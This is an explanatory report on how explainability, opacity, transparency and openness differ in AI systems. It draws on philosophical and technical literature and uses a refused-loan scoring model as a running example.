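# Explainability, opacity, transparency and openness in AI systems

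## The four properties and the questions they answer

Explainability, opacity, transparency and openness are separate properties of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, though people often use the words as if they marked points on a single scale from a sealed "black box" to a fully open and explained system. All four concern who can find out how a system works. A company can publish a great deal about a system that nobody understands, and a bank can give a customer a clear reason for a decision while keeping the system itself secret. The research field that tries to make AI outputs understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI.

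### Models, weights and training

A model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, such as a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected units that each do a small calculation. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Together, the weights determine which output the model produces for any input.

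A training algorithm normally sets the weights, using data that the developers collect. For a lender, this data might be the records of past borrowers and whether each one repaid. The algorithm repeatedly runs these examples through the model, measures the errors in the outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of researchers, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which a person writes the instructions that a program follows.

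The difference matters to anyone who wants to know why a program did something. A programmer at a bank could write the rule "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income", and anyone who can read the code could find and dispute it. A trained network contains no such line of code. The philosopher Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the general form of the model, the learning algorithm and the data, but don't usually set individual weights. This is much of the method's appeal, since training often finds solutions that no programmer would have thought of. It also means that a developer can look up every weight and still not know how they combine, because they interact in complicated ways.

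Size adds to the difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had 1 trillion in 2025, according to figures collected in *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026).

Weights usually come from training and nobody can read them, but there are exceptions to both rules. McCulloch and Pitts set every connection of small networks by hand to make them compute logical functions. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), an AI agent does the programming instead, writing the weights directly in code, and every edit has to be interpretable. Trained weights are harder to read. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a technical report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the raw weights of a small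 network to name the game it had learned. GPT-6 Astra also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. In the paper's own experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was given the complete weights of small networks as plain text, with no tools, and several of its claims about them failed when the researchers checked. So whether anyone can read a set of weights depends on the reader and the size of the network, and the answer may change.

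### Four questions

A system is opaque to someone at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining what it does. Zednik takes this definition from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulations. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system, so the same model can be opaque to a customer and clear to an engineer. It can also stop being opaque to the customer, whether the obstacle was secrecy, a lack of technical training or the scale of the model. A black box is a system that someone knows only by its inputs and outputs.

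An organisation is transparent to the extent that it discloses information about a system's workings, development, data or use to some audience. That audience may be the public or a single regulator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) points out that transparency can simply mean that the information is available, whether or not a human could easily follow it.

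Openness means giving people parts of the system itself, not just information about it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "open source" for models whose essential components, including code and training data, anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. It notes that people still disagree about which components are essential.

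Explainability concerns the output. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define an explainable system as one that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. A related term, interpretability, is the degree to which people can understand how the model itself works. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by the questions they address. Interpretability concerns how the model functions internally, and explainability concerns why it made a particular decision.

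| Property | Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | What does this person not know about how the system reaches its outputs? | The person's knowledge |
| Transparency | What has the organisation disclosed, and to whom? | The disclosures and their recipients |
| Openness | What may others take, study, change and share? | The released files and their licence |
| Explainability | Can anyone account for this output in terms this audience understands? | The account, checked against the model and tried on the audience |

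Opacity is a lack of knowledge about an AI system. Explainability, transparency and openness are possible ways to provide that knowledge, and how much each provides depends on who is asking.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a model that scores loan applications from two inputs, income and debt. The lender approves every application that scores 50 or more. One applicant scores 35, and the lender refuses the loan.

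Someone at the lender chose the cut-off of 50. That rule is part of the system, meaning the model together with the software and procedures around it, whereas the model produced the score of 35 using its trained weights. The model could be very simple, with one weight for income and another for debt, so that a person could check the score on a calculator. But a model with the same two inputs could also be a network with thousands of weights, which would be much harder to read.

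*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan application to show that people in different positions need different things from a system. Zednik develops the same example.

The applicant knows about the refusal and perhaps the score, but not which input led to the refusal or what would have changed the result. With transparency, the applicant would know that a model scored the application, that it used income and debt, and that the passing score was 50. Openness would allow the applicant to download the model and try other figures, which is useful to someone who can program or who knows a consumer group that can. Explainability would let the applicant understand why the score was 35. Perhaps the debt lowered it, and the same income with a smaller debt would have reached 50. Zednik points out that an explanation for applicants need not involve looking inside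 the system, because they need to know how their own circumstances affected the result, not how the software stores or manipulates the figures.

The bank's clerk has simpler needs. In Zednik's version, a teller who enters a date of birth in the wrong format cannot get a meaningful result, and a back-office employee who does not know that an output of 0.794 means high risk cannot make a sound decision. Both are cases of opacity, and a decent manual would fix them by providing a simple form of transparency. The clerk gains little from open weights, but an explanation of the 35 gives the clerk something to tell the applicant. If the explanation points to the debt, the clerk can first check whether somebody mistyped it.

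An auditor has to judge the lender's practice across many applicants. Zednik's example is a model that has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk, which an auditor has to detect in order to stop. The lender can be transparent to the auditor alone, by handing over training data and test results that customers never see. If the weights are public, auditors and journalists can also test the model without the lender's cooperation. Explanations help with individual complaints, but Tomsett and colleagues add that someone investigating an old decision needs the explanation as it stood at the time, so the system must either store its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly. This may take a lot of resources when the model keeps changing.

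A model can be completely transparent and open and still be opaque to its developers. If the lender built the model itself, its developers already have the weights, the code and the training data. Further disclosure would tell them nothing new, and a public release might help them only if outsiders studied the model. They may still be unable to tell why this applicant scored 35. Zednik argues that the useful knowledge is often about the more abstract patterns a network has learned to represent, rather than single weights. An explanation based on those patterns could show a developer what to change.

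Tomsett and colleagues divide needs in a similar way. They judge that creators and examiners need both explanations and transparency, while the employees who decide on loans mainly need explanations. Past borrowers whose records went into the training data never see an output, so only transparency is useful to them. They reached these judgements by discussing scenarios and did not test them on actual employees or borrowers.

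### Rival vocabularies

Other writers use the same words differently, so a reader comparing papers can easily mistake a difference in terminology for a disagreement about the facts.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses interpretability as an umbrella term for transparency and post-hoc explanations. Transparency answers the question "how does the model work?" Here it means understanding the mechanism, and Lipton considers it at the level of the whole model, its parts and the training algorithm. Post-hoc explanations come from examining a model after training and answer the question "what else can the model tell me?"

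Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat explainability as the broader concept. They describe it as actively clarifying what a model does, and describe interpretability, which they also call transparency, as a passive characteristic. They criticize the "interchangeable misuse" of interpretability and explainability, yet their own glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in understandable terms, which suggests that the distinction is hard to maintain even for people who set out to make it.

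A third group treats transparency as the umbrella term. Both Hohensinner et al. and Ramachandram et al. place explainable and interpretable AI within it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* does the same, but treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms favoured by different professions, with data scientists preferring the first word and most policy documents the second. In an older scheme, *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) called a system interpretable if its users could analyse its mechanisms mathematically, which most bank customers could not do.

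Researchers disagree even about how interpretability and explainability are logically related. In *GFGE*, a proposed framework for describing how explanations come about, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in the literature and no consensus. Some researchers hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The rest use the words as synonyms.

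A book chapter on AI in schools shows how easily these terms are confused. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, observed that inconsistent terms cause misunderstandings and proposed Lipton's taxonomy as a remedy. But they described and diagrammed that taxonomy with explainability at the top and transparency and interpretability beneath it. In notes marked as added after publication, which appear in the version they posted online in November 2026, they acknowledge that Lipton's overarching term is interpretability. They also correct a definition of explainability attributed to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had given it for interpretability. They attribute both errors to oversight.

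Much of the research lacks formal definitions. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, while 77% proposed a new method. A language model read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about each one. Its answers agreed with the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of 25. This is a small check, but the gap between 11% and 77% is wide enough that a fair number of errors would not close it.

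The rest of this report uses these terms as the table defines them, with interpretability meaning understanding of the model itself. The first drawback is that using transparency to mean disclosure conflicts with other work. Lipton and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it, and Zednik uses transparency for the removal of opacity. In place of their "transparent model", this report uses "inherently interpretable model", meaning one simple enough in form for a person to read directly, such as a short list of rules.

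Explainability then has a wider meaning than some specialists would like. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve the term for methods that people apply to a model after training, and treat interpretable models separately. Under the wider meaning, a lender who can read the reason for the 35 directly from a two-weight formula has an explainable output without any extra method. Interpretability and explainability therefore overlap in simple models and differ only when the model is too complicated to read.

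Because opacity and explainability are defined relative to particular people, a model also can't have a single grade for either. The applicant and the developer can disagree about whether the score is explainable and both be right. Zhong accepts the same limit on the definitions in *GFGE*. They depend on the observer and are not measurement scales, so finding out whether a particular person has understood an explanation takes a separate test.

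## Opacity: what makes an AI system a black box

The idea of opacity came into the study of AI from the philosophy of computer simulation. A climate simulation performs more calculations than anybody could check by hand, and philosophers asked what this meant for the scientists who relied on it. In that debate, Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a process as opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all its relevant elements. Zednik borrowed this definition, and most writers on opaque AI still start from it.

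### Opaque to whom, and when

Under this definition, whether a system is opaque can depend on the process, the person and the time. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people differ in what they know about a system and what they want from it, so they consider different elements relevant. Often there is no agreed standard for which elements should count. A customer and a lender may therefore agree on who knows what about a scoring model but disagree about whether it is opaque, because they disagree about what the customer needs to know.

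Opacity depends on time because knowledge grows. Scientists often run simulations because they cannot solve the underlying equations exactly. Humphreys notes that if mathematicians found an exact solution, the route from the equations to the result would no longer be opaque, even though the equations would be the same.

Humphreys also defines a stronger condition. A process is essentially opaque to someone who, given the kind of being they are, could not know all its relevant elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, since no person or group could in practice reproduce the calculations. He dates the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first used electronic computers to automate the work between a theory and its application. Greif stresses that "essentially" refers to limits on human abilities in the real world, not to a logical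 impossibility. A process that is essentially opaque to people could still be clear to another agent, such as an AI system. GPT-6 Astra's success in naming a game from the raw weights of a small network suggests that this possibility is worth taking seriously.

The word "all" weakens the definition because it puts a developer who is missing one relevant detail in the same class as a customer who knows nothing. Humphreys says in a footnote that readers can construct their own definition of partial opacity. Beisbart (2021) instead makes opacity a matter of degree, depending on how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why the outcomes arise. This fits ordinary usage better, though it leaves open how to measure the difficulty.

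### Access and checking

Knowing an element of a process could mean several things. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) make it more exact by treating the process as a justification, meaning an argument whose steps lead to a result. To know the steps, a person must have access to all of them and be able to survey them, or check them in a finite time. Their definition is worded as if a process were opaque only when both conditions fail, but their discussion treats either failure as enough.

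Suppose someone who understands a computer's circuits writes a program directly in machine code that displays the words "hello world". The program is not opaque to this person, who can justify every step. This doesn't require re-examining every circuit, because someone who already knows how a half-adder works (a circuit that adds two binary digits) can rely on its result. With a much longer program, the same person would have the same access but would run out of time to justify every step.

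A person may be unable to check how an AI system reached a result because they lack access to its steps or because there are too many steps to check. A loan applicant refused for a score of 35 has no access to the steps behind the score, while the lender's developer has access to all of them. If the model has two weights, the developer can check every step in a few minutes. Checking a trillion multiplications at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

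Speed alone does not make a system opaque. Humphreys stressed how fast simulations run, but Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow as it happens, and people can still examine it afterwards.

Checking every multiplication would confirm that the computer can multiply, but the applicant wanted a justification for the score of 35. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) builds on Durán and Formanek's definition and argues that people worry about opacity because they expect decisions to come with reasons. Someone who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants to know more than what caused the refusal.

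Durán and Formanek mainly ask whether scientists may believe results they cannot check. They argue that scientists may if the process is reliable, and that testing, a record of past success and expert knowledge can provide evidence of its reliability. A person can therefore have good grounds for relying on a system that remains opaque. But a loan applicant with an unusual history may not be reassured by the lender's record with other applicants.

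### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three causes of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as those used for spam filtering, search, fraud detection and credit scoring.

Secrecy occurs when a company or government agency chooses to withhold the code, data or rules, perhaps to protect them from competitors, avoid scrutiny or stop people from gaming the system. The operator of a spam filter, for example, has good reason not to tell spammers how it works. Outsiders can't see the withheld information, but employees with the right permissions can. Disclosing it ends the secrecy for whoever receives it.

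Even if a system were fully published, technical illiteracy would keep it opaque to most people, though to hardly any developers. Reading code is a specialist skill, and people who lack it learn about as little from a public program as from a hidden one. Burrell proposes wider education in programming and computational thinking, which takes years.

The remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people think. Burrell describes it as a conflict between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the demands of human-scale reasoning. A dimension is a quantity that can vary independently. A person can draw the behaviour of a model with two inputs, such as income and debt, on a sheet of paper, but a model that reads images or emails may have thousands of inputs. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors and does not require any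 part of the result to match a concept that people already have. The mismatch affects everyone, including the people who built the model, and is the hardest source of opacity to remove. Developers can choose a simpler model or reduce the number of inputs, and Burrell considers whether organisations should avoid machine learning altogether in some critical areas.

She examined the code of two small systems to observe the mismatch. She could read the code and nobody was hiding it, so neither secrecy nor illiteracy could explain anything that remained obscure.

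One of Burrell's examples was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. Burrell looked at its weights and found no pattern that a person could recognise, although the network could tell the digits apart. Burrell also found no sign that the units inside the network divided the task as a person might, by breaking a digit into parts such as a horizontal bar, a diagonal line or a closed loop.

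The spam filter was easier to read. It ignored word order and gave each word in an email a weight, so Burrell could see which words counted most towards a classification as spam, and many were quite ordinary. She compared this with how a person reads the well-known scam in which a stranger writes from Nigeria about a large sum of money. People recognise the genre and notice the story and what the writer is trying to get them to do. The filter added up the words' separate weights, and Burrell could not turn that sum into an interpretation of the email.

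Both systems are very small, and one researcher's failure to find a pattern does not prove that there is none. But they show that a knowledgeable person can see everything in a system and still lack the kind of understanding they wanted. The spam filter is the more surprising case, because it was not opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense. Burrell could access and check its steps, but she could not give them a meaning that matched her own reading of the email.

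### A model can be readable and still uninformative

Many researchers in explainable AI would have called that spam filter transparent. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, describe a "received view" in the field that opacity is a built-in property of complicated models. On this view, neural networks are opaque, while decision trees, lists of rules and linear models (which add up weighted inputs, as the spam filter did) are not. They suggest that this view reflects the interests of computer scientists, who mostly want to understand how a model works internally and check its reliability, both of which are easier with a simple model.

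How opaque a system seems can depend on what someone wants to understand. Facchini and Termine report that neuroscientists who build computational models of human vision regard neural networks as more transparent than rule-based models. A network can reproduce high-level visual abilities and help explain how a brain-like system could have them. A molecular biologist who wants to know how genetic mutations lead to a disease may find a network and a decision tree equally opaque, because neither contains the biological mechanism.

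They divide opacity into three forms to account for such cases. The familiar form, access opacity, arises when people have limited access to the elements they need to explain, predict or control the system. Having access to an element means knowing where it is and what role it plays, so having a file of weights is not enough. Burrell's three sources of opacity are all causes of access opacity.

Facchini and Termine add that each component of a system can be opaque separately. A person could understand a model reasonably well, for example, and know almost nothing about its training data. The owner may withhold the data, or it may be too large and varied for anyone to check. If the system learned from an open environment such as the web, it may be impossible to work out later which data influenced it. Developers also often convert data into a numerical form that suits the training method, and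 people may be unable to read the result or convert it back.

Semantic opacity concerns what a system's parts and steps mean. In the rule "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income", every term refers to something in the applicant's life. A weight deep inside a network has only an instrumental meaning, which is that its value helped reduce errors in training. The steps of a calculation can lack meaning even when its parts have some. In Burrell's spam filter, each weight belonged to a word that anyone could understand, but adding up the weights did not correspond to any way of reading an email.

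A system has link opacity when scientists use it to study a phenomenon and it does not give them enough information about the causes, mechanisms or laws involved. For example, a model can learn from observations what usually accompanies salt in water, but predicting what would happen if somebody added salt requires causal knowledge, which correlations alone do not provide. The biologist's decision tree has this problem even though anyone can read it from top to bottom.

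Facchini and Termine attribute link opacity to AI systems' inability to imagine hypotheses beyond the observed data. That is too sweeping a claim about AI in general, and their concept doesn't depend on it. A model trained only to predict can be very accurate and still leave the cause of what it predicts unknown.

Their categories also suggest a more modest reading of the claim about neuroscience. The network has less link opacity than a list of rules because neuroscientists can learn more about vision from it, but this doesn't make its weights easier to read. A neuroscientist would find it about as hard as anyone else to work out why the network had mislabelled a particular photograph. Facchini and Termine hold that the three forms of opacity are logically independent, so the same network can be informative about the brain and obscure in its own workings.

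### Can experts always find out?

Müller classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of how a system reached its output and whether they could get it. Under shallow opacity, the person affected lacks this knowledge, but the institution could find out if it wanted to. A bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided" is using its power over the customer, and Müller notes that this can happen without AI. Under standard opacity, even the experts lack this knowledge. Developers of a neural network often cannot explain its output even after research, and this is what people usually mean by the black box problem.

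Müller adds the concept of deep opacity, where even experts cannot possibly know the answers to some questions, however well they have designed the algorithms. His argument is about data, not very large neural networks. He lists questions that privacy law may require someone to answer, such as whether a dataset contains personal information, whether anyone could identify the people in it, and what else someone could derive from it. An expert can say what a particular method reveals about a particular dataset, but nobody can say what future methods will reveal or what will emerge when someone combines the data with another dataset.

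Müller gives the example of hospitals that used to monitor premature babies continuously and discard almost all of the readings. When researchers analysed such readings in bulk, they found early signs of potentially fatal conditions, before any symptoms had appeared. A doctor who had asked the parents for permission to keep the readings could not have told them that this would be found. Müller concludes that people often cannot give informed consent to the use of their data, because nobody can tell them what they would be consenting to.

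Seven years earlier, Kroll (2018) defended nearly the opposite position in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, writing that "no system is wholly inscrutable". Somebody builds each system for a purpose and decides it is good enough to use. That person must have had reasons, and others can demand to see them. They can ask how the designers chose the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. They can also measure what the system does. Kroll cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. It needed scores and outcomes to find this, but didn't need to know how the software produced any single score.

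For Kroll, remaining inscrutability is a choice by the people in control, and in bad cases he calls it malpractice. This is convincing for shallow opacity, where the institution could find the reasons and does not share them. It helps less with standard opacity. Kroll accepts that learned models are generally difficult to understand at the level of their mechanism, that mathematics limits what anyone can prove about software, and that audits are not guaranteed to uncover how a system works. His claim survives these concessions because it is only that no system is wholly inscrutable. There is always something to find out about a system, and somebody who ought to have found it out, even when nobody knows why one applicant scored 35.

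Deep opacity is an even harder problem for Kroll's argument. The designers' reasons cover only the uses they had in mind and their tests only the methods they had, so neither covers what a stranger may do with the data ten years later. However, Kroll does not demand perfect foresight. He says people can constrain effects they cannot predict, and Müller himself describes a technique for doing so.

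The technique is called differential privacy, and one version works by tossing a coin. Suppose researchers ask people an embarrassing yes-or-no question. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they give a random answer, with yes and no equally likely. If a share *p* of the population would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

*q* = 1/4 + *p*/2

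since half the people answer at random and half of those say yes. If 40% say yes, the researchers can estimate that the true figure is 30%. They never learn whether any particular yes was true. The answer still gives them a hint, because people whose true answer is yes are three times as likely to say it, with a probability of 3/4 against 1/4. So the method limits what a response can reveal without reducing it to nothing. The limit comes from the coin, and no later method of analysing that response can get around it.

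Müller is right that experts cannot list everything that a collection of identifiable records might one day reveal. But they can sometimes justify a limit on what it will reveal about one person, if they set that limit before they collect or release the data. Kroll wants to hold them responsible for this sort of choice. Once the identifiable records are public, his argument is still a basis for assigning blame, but not for predicting what the records might reveal.

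### Boxes that nobody has needed to open

Kroll's confidence in good design has a precedent in the debate about simulations, where the philosopher Julian Newman claimed that well-built software is not opaque, because its modular structure lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one component from the people working on another so that nobody has to think about everything at once.

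In *Science in Action*, the sociologist Bruno Latour (1987) describes the same habit in science and technology generally. He takes the term "black box" from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. When a piece of machinery was too complex, researchers in that field drew a box in its place and considered only the input and output.

Latour's example is a computer scientist who displayed the double helix of DNA on an Eclipse computer in Paris in 1985. He had no reason to question the shape of the molecule or the design of the machine. But in 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick had been unsure whether DNA had two strands or three, and in 1980 engineers were struggling to keep a prototype of the computer running for more than a few seconds. People argued about both until they worked, and then everyone else could simply use them.

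In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour calls this process blackboxing and concludes that, paradoxically, "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become". This can happen even when nothing is hidden and the inside is understandable, because people have no reason to look until something fails. When an overhead projector breaks down during a lecture, for example, the repairers open it and everybody remembers that it has a lens and a bulb. Each part may be another black box, which someone can open in turn.

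A lender's scoring model can become a black box in this way after several years without complaints. Staff stop asking how it works, and the people who chose its inputs move to other jobs. But a neural network may be harder to inspect than a projector. The repairers know what a projector's bulb is for, whereas Burrell could not find comparable parts in her digit recogniser. If the lender investigates only after something has gone wrong, it may find a kind of opacity that is much harder to remove, and that nobody noticed while the model seemed to work.

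### The opposite of opacity

Writers disagree about what the opposite of opacity is. Creel states in a footnote that opacity is a lack of transparency and vice versa, and Lipton likewise calls transparency the opposite of opacity. Much of the explainable-AI literature instead treats opacity as a lack of explainability, a technical problem that better methods can solve. Greif contrasts this with the view that some opacity is essential and no such method can remove it.

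Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of words. Creel uses "transparency" to mean knowledge of a system's algorithm, its code or a particular run of the program, not the disclosure of information about them. With that meaning, her equation is close to a definition. She also sets aside secrecy and users' lack of relevant training from the start, to concentrate on opacity that troubles skilled people. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists have considered using neural networks to decide which particle collisions to record. The detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and the system keeps about 100. Physicists might never learn why a neural network discarded the rest. They would already have the software and the skill to read it, so disclosure would give them nothing new.

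If transparency means disclosure, it counters only secrecy, which is one of several sources of opacity. Kroll calls transparency the "natural antidote" to opacity, but adds that releasing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Opacity in general is a lack of knowledge, and how a person might gain that knowledge depends on the source of the opacity. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that no single strategy for addressing opacity is best in every case.

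| Source of opacity | Would disclosure remove it? | Would an explanation of the output remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes, for whoever receives the information | Only for that output |
| Technical illiteracy | Only if the information is in terms the person understands | It can, for that output |
| Mismatch between training and human reasoning | No, since developers already have everything | Only so far as the explanation matches what the model does |
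| Model that leaves out causes or mechanisms | No | No, because the missing facts concern the world |
| Unknown future uses of data | No | No, though limits on the data reduce the risk |
| Success that stops people looking | Only if somebody reads it | Only if somebody asks for one |

The case for explainable-AI research is strongest in the third row, where experts have every file and still do not understand the output. An explanation is an obvious thing to try there, though it may not work.

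A single system can combine several of these sources of opacity, and they affect people differently. Suppose the lender publishes a large scoring network. This ends the secrecy but hardly helps an applicant who cannot program. A consumer group's programmer can run and test the model, but still faces the same mismatch as the lender's own developers. Even if someone could explain every weight, an economist would need evidence from outside the model to learn whether debt causes people to default or merely accompanies some other cause.

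## Transparency: disclosing how a system works

A lender that promises a transparent scoring model might mean that it will disclose where the training data came from, what the model is for, how often it erred in tests and which applicants it handles badly. Or it might mean that the model is legible, so that anyone who looks at it can follow how it works. A lender can fully keep either promise without doing anything about the other.

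### What organisations disclose

Much of what people want disclosed about AI systems has little to do with the inside of a model. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) describes a report on "algorithmic transparency" in which the algorithm was only one of seven matters to address, alongside data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI developers on what they disclose, and some laws now require such disclosures.

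Anyone who demands transparency also has to specify the audience. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, De Laat (2017) separates the stages that can be disclosed (collecting data, building the model and using it for decisions) from the possible recipients (oversight bodies, the people affected or the general public). A lender could give a regulator all its training records, show each applicant their own entries and publish a summary for everyone else.

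Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) set a higher standard for transparency in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*. Relevant and understandable information must be available and accessible to some audience, and sufficient for that audience's purpose. A lender that published 900 pages of engineering notes would disclose a lot but would not be transparent to most applicants by this standard. They also point out that information can come out without the organisation's consent, for example through a leak. These conditions are a good test of whether a disclosure is useful, even for people who use "transparency" to mean disclosure alone.

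### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Legibility also has parts, which Creel, who writes mainly about scientific computing, calls functional, structural and run transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program follows. An algorithm here is an abstract procedure, which programmers can write in many languages and arrangements of code. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

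People can lack functional transparency even when they set up the whole process. In genetic programming, a computer generates a pool of small programs, tests them on a task, keeps the best, and then swaps and randomly alters pieces of them to make the next generation. Everyone involved knows how the winning program was produced, but it may be so long and unintuitive that nobody knows what procedure it follows. The same can happen with programs that people write themselves. Climate scientists build large models by joining smaller ones for clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and they often need "kludges", local fixes that make the parts work together without a theoretical justification. After enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm the scientists intended.

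Creel's example of missing structural transparency comes from the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project. Its scientists knew what calculation they wanted and computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

Creel illustrates run transparency with balloon-borne telescopes. Cosmic rays can disrupt their electronics, flipping bits and corrupting the data, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. She puts biased input in the same category. If a score for predicting reoffending uses the number of past arrests, and police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the score will reflect that difference. To find the bias, an investigator has to know how the data was collected, because the code may show no sign of it.

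Commercial AI services have this problem as well. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began complaining in early August, but the company at first found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bugs were in the request-routing logic and code compilation of a service that runs on three hardware platforms. Understanding every weight in Claude would therefore not have revealed them. Outsiders can rarely examine this infrastructure, and in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that it does not typically share this level of detail about it.

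Creel argues that a person can have any one of the three kinds of knowledge without the others. The cosmologists knew their algorithm without knowing how the packages carried it out, and even perfect knowledge of both would not have revealed a flipped bit. In another of her cases, Google researchers wanted to know which features an image-recognition network used to identify dumbbells. They started with random noise and repeatedly altered it to make the network more likely to class it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures included arms, probably because the training photographs usually showed someone lifting the weights. The researchers learned something about the data, which Creel counts as run transparency, but they did not learn which units in the network to change. Researchers with this sort of problem typically retrain the model on better examples.

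Structural transparency alone is harder to imagine, since knowing how code carries out an algorithm seems to require knowing which algorithm it is. Creel's example is a small neural network. A person with the weights and an image can trace every unit's response and arrive at the right output without knowing why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributed. Elsewhere she asks for more than this, since she includes understanding how the code brings about the result in structural transparency.

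### What a person can do with a model

Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent, and the lender's two-weight formula is transparent in all three. It is simulatable because a person can work through every calculation from the weights and an applicant's figures in a reasonable time. It is decomposable because every part has an intuitive meaning, with one weight for income and the other for debt. It also has algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. For linear models like this one, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep neural networks on new problems.

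Simulatability depends on whether the person wants to follow one output or the whole model. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints (2²⁰), but any one applicant passes through only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests there may be two versions of the concept, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to produce an output. Creel objects that tracing one path is not enough to make a model transparent, since the path might be short by luck, as when a program stops at once with an error message. Seeing the 20 questions may satisfy an applicant, but an auditor looking for unfair treatment also needs to know about the other endpoints.

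Decomposability can also be misleading. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts flu risk. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since people at high risk may be more likely to get vaccinated. Someone who saw only a positive weight could wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arrange the three senses of transparency as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, however, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, a lender could build a model with three weights and inputs labelled only A, B and C, and anyone could calculate the score without knowing what any of the weights meant.

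A model's type doesn't determine how transparent it is. Lipton warns that very large linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who compare interpretable models therefore have to control for size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, limits the depth of its standard decision trees and searches for short formulas to keep both simulatable.

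### Reading a hundred billion weights

Suppose a company disclosed everything about a model with 100 billion weights, and someone sat down to read them at one per second. There are about 31.6 million seconds in a year, so the reading would take

100,000,000,000 ÷ 31,557,600 ≈ 3,170 years.

A weight has no meaning by itself, so reading all of a model's weights would not show what the model does. A team of 3,170 people who never slept could finish in a year, each having read about 32 million numbers, and none of them would know. A tiny network might multiply an applicant's debt by one weight and then multiply the result by another. It would multiply debt by 6 whether the weights were 2 and 3 or 6 and 1. Someone comparing only the first weights would see a large difference between two networks that always give the same output. Large networks combine huge numbers of such routes, with steps between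 them that are not simple multiplication.

The weights would be only part of a full disclosure. The other parts are often more informative.

| What the company discloses | What a reader could find out | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended users | Whether somebody is using the model for a job it was not built for | Whether it does the intended job well |
| Training data | Which groups are missing and which records are wrong | Which examples led to a particular output |
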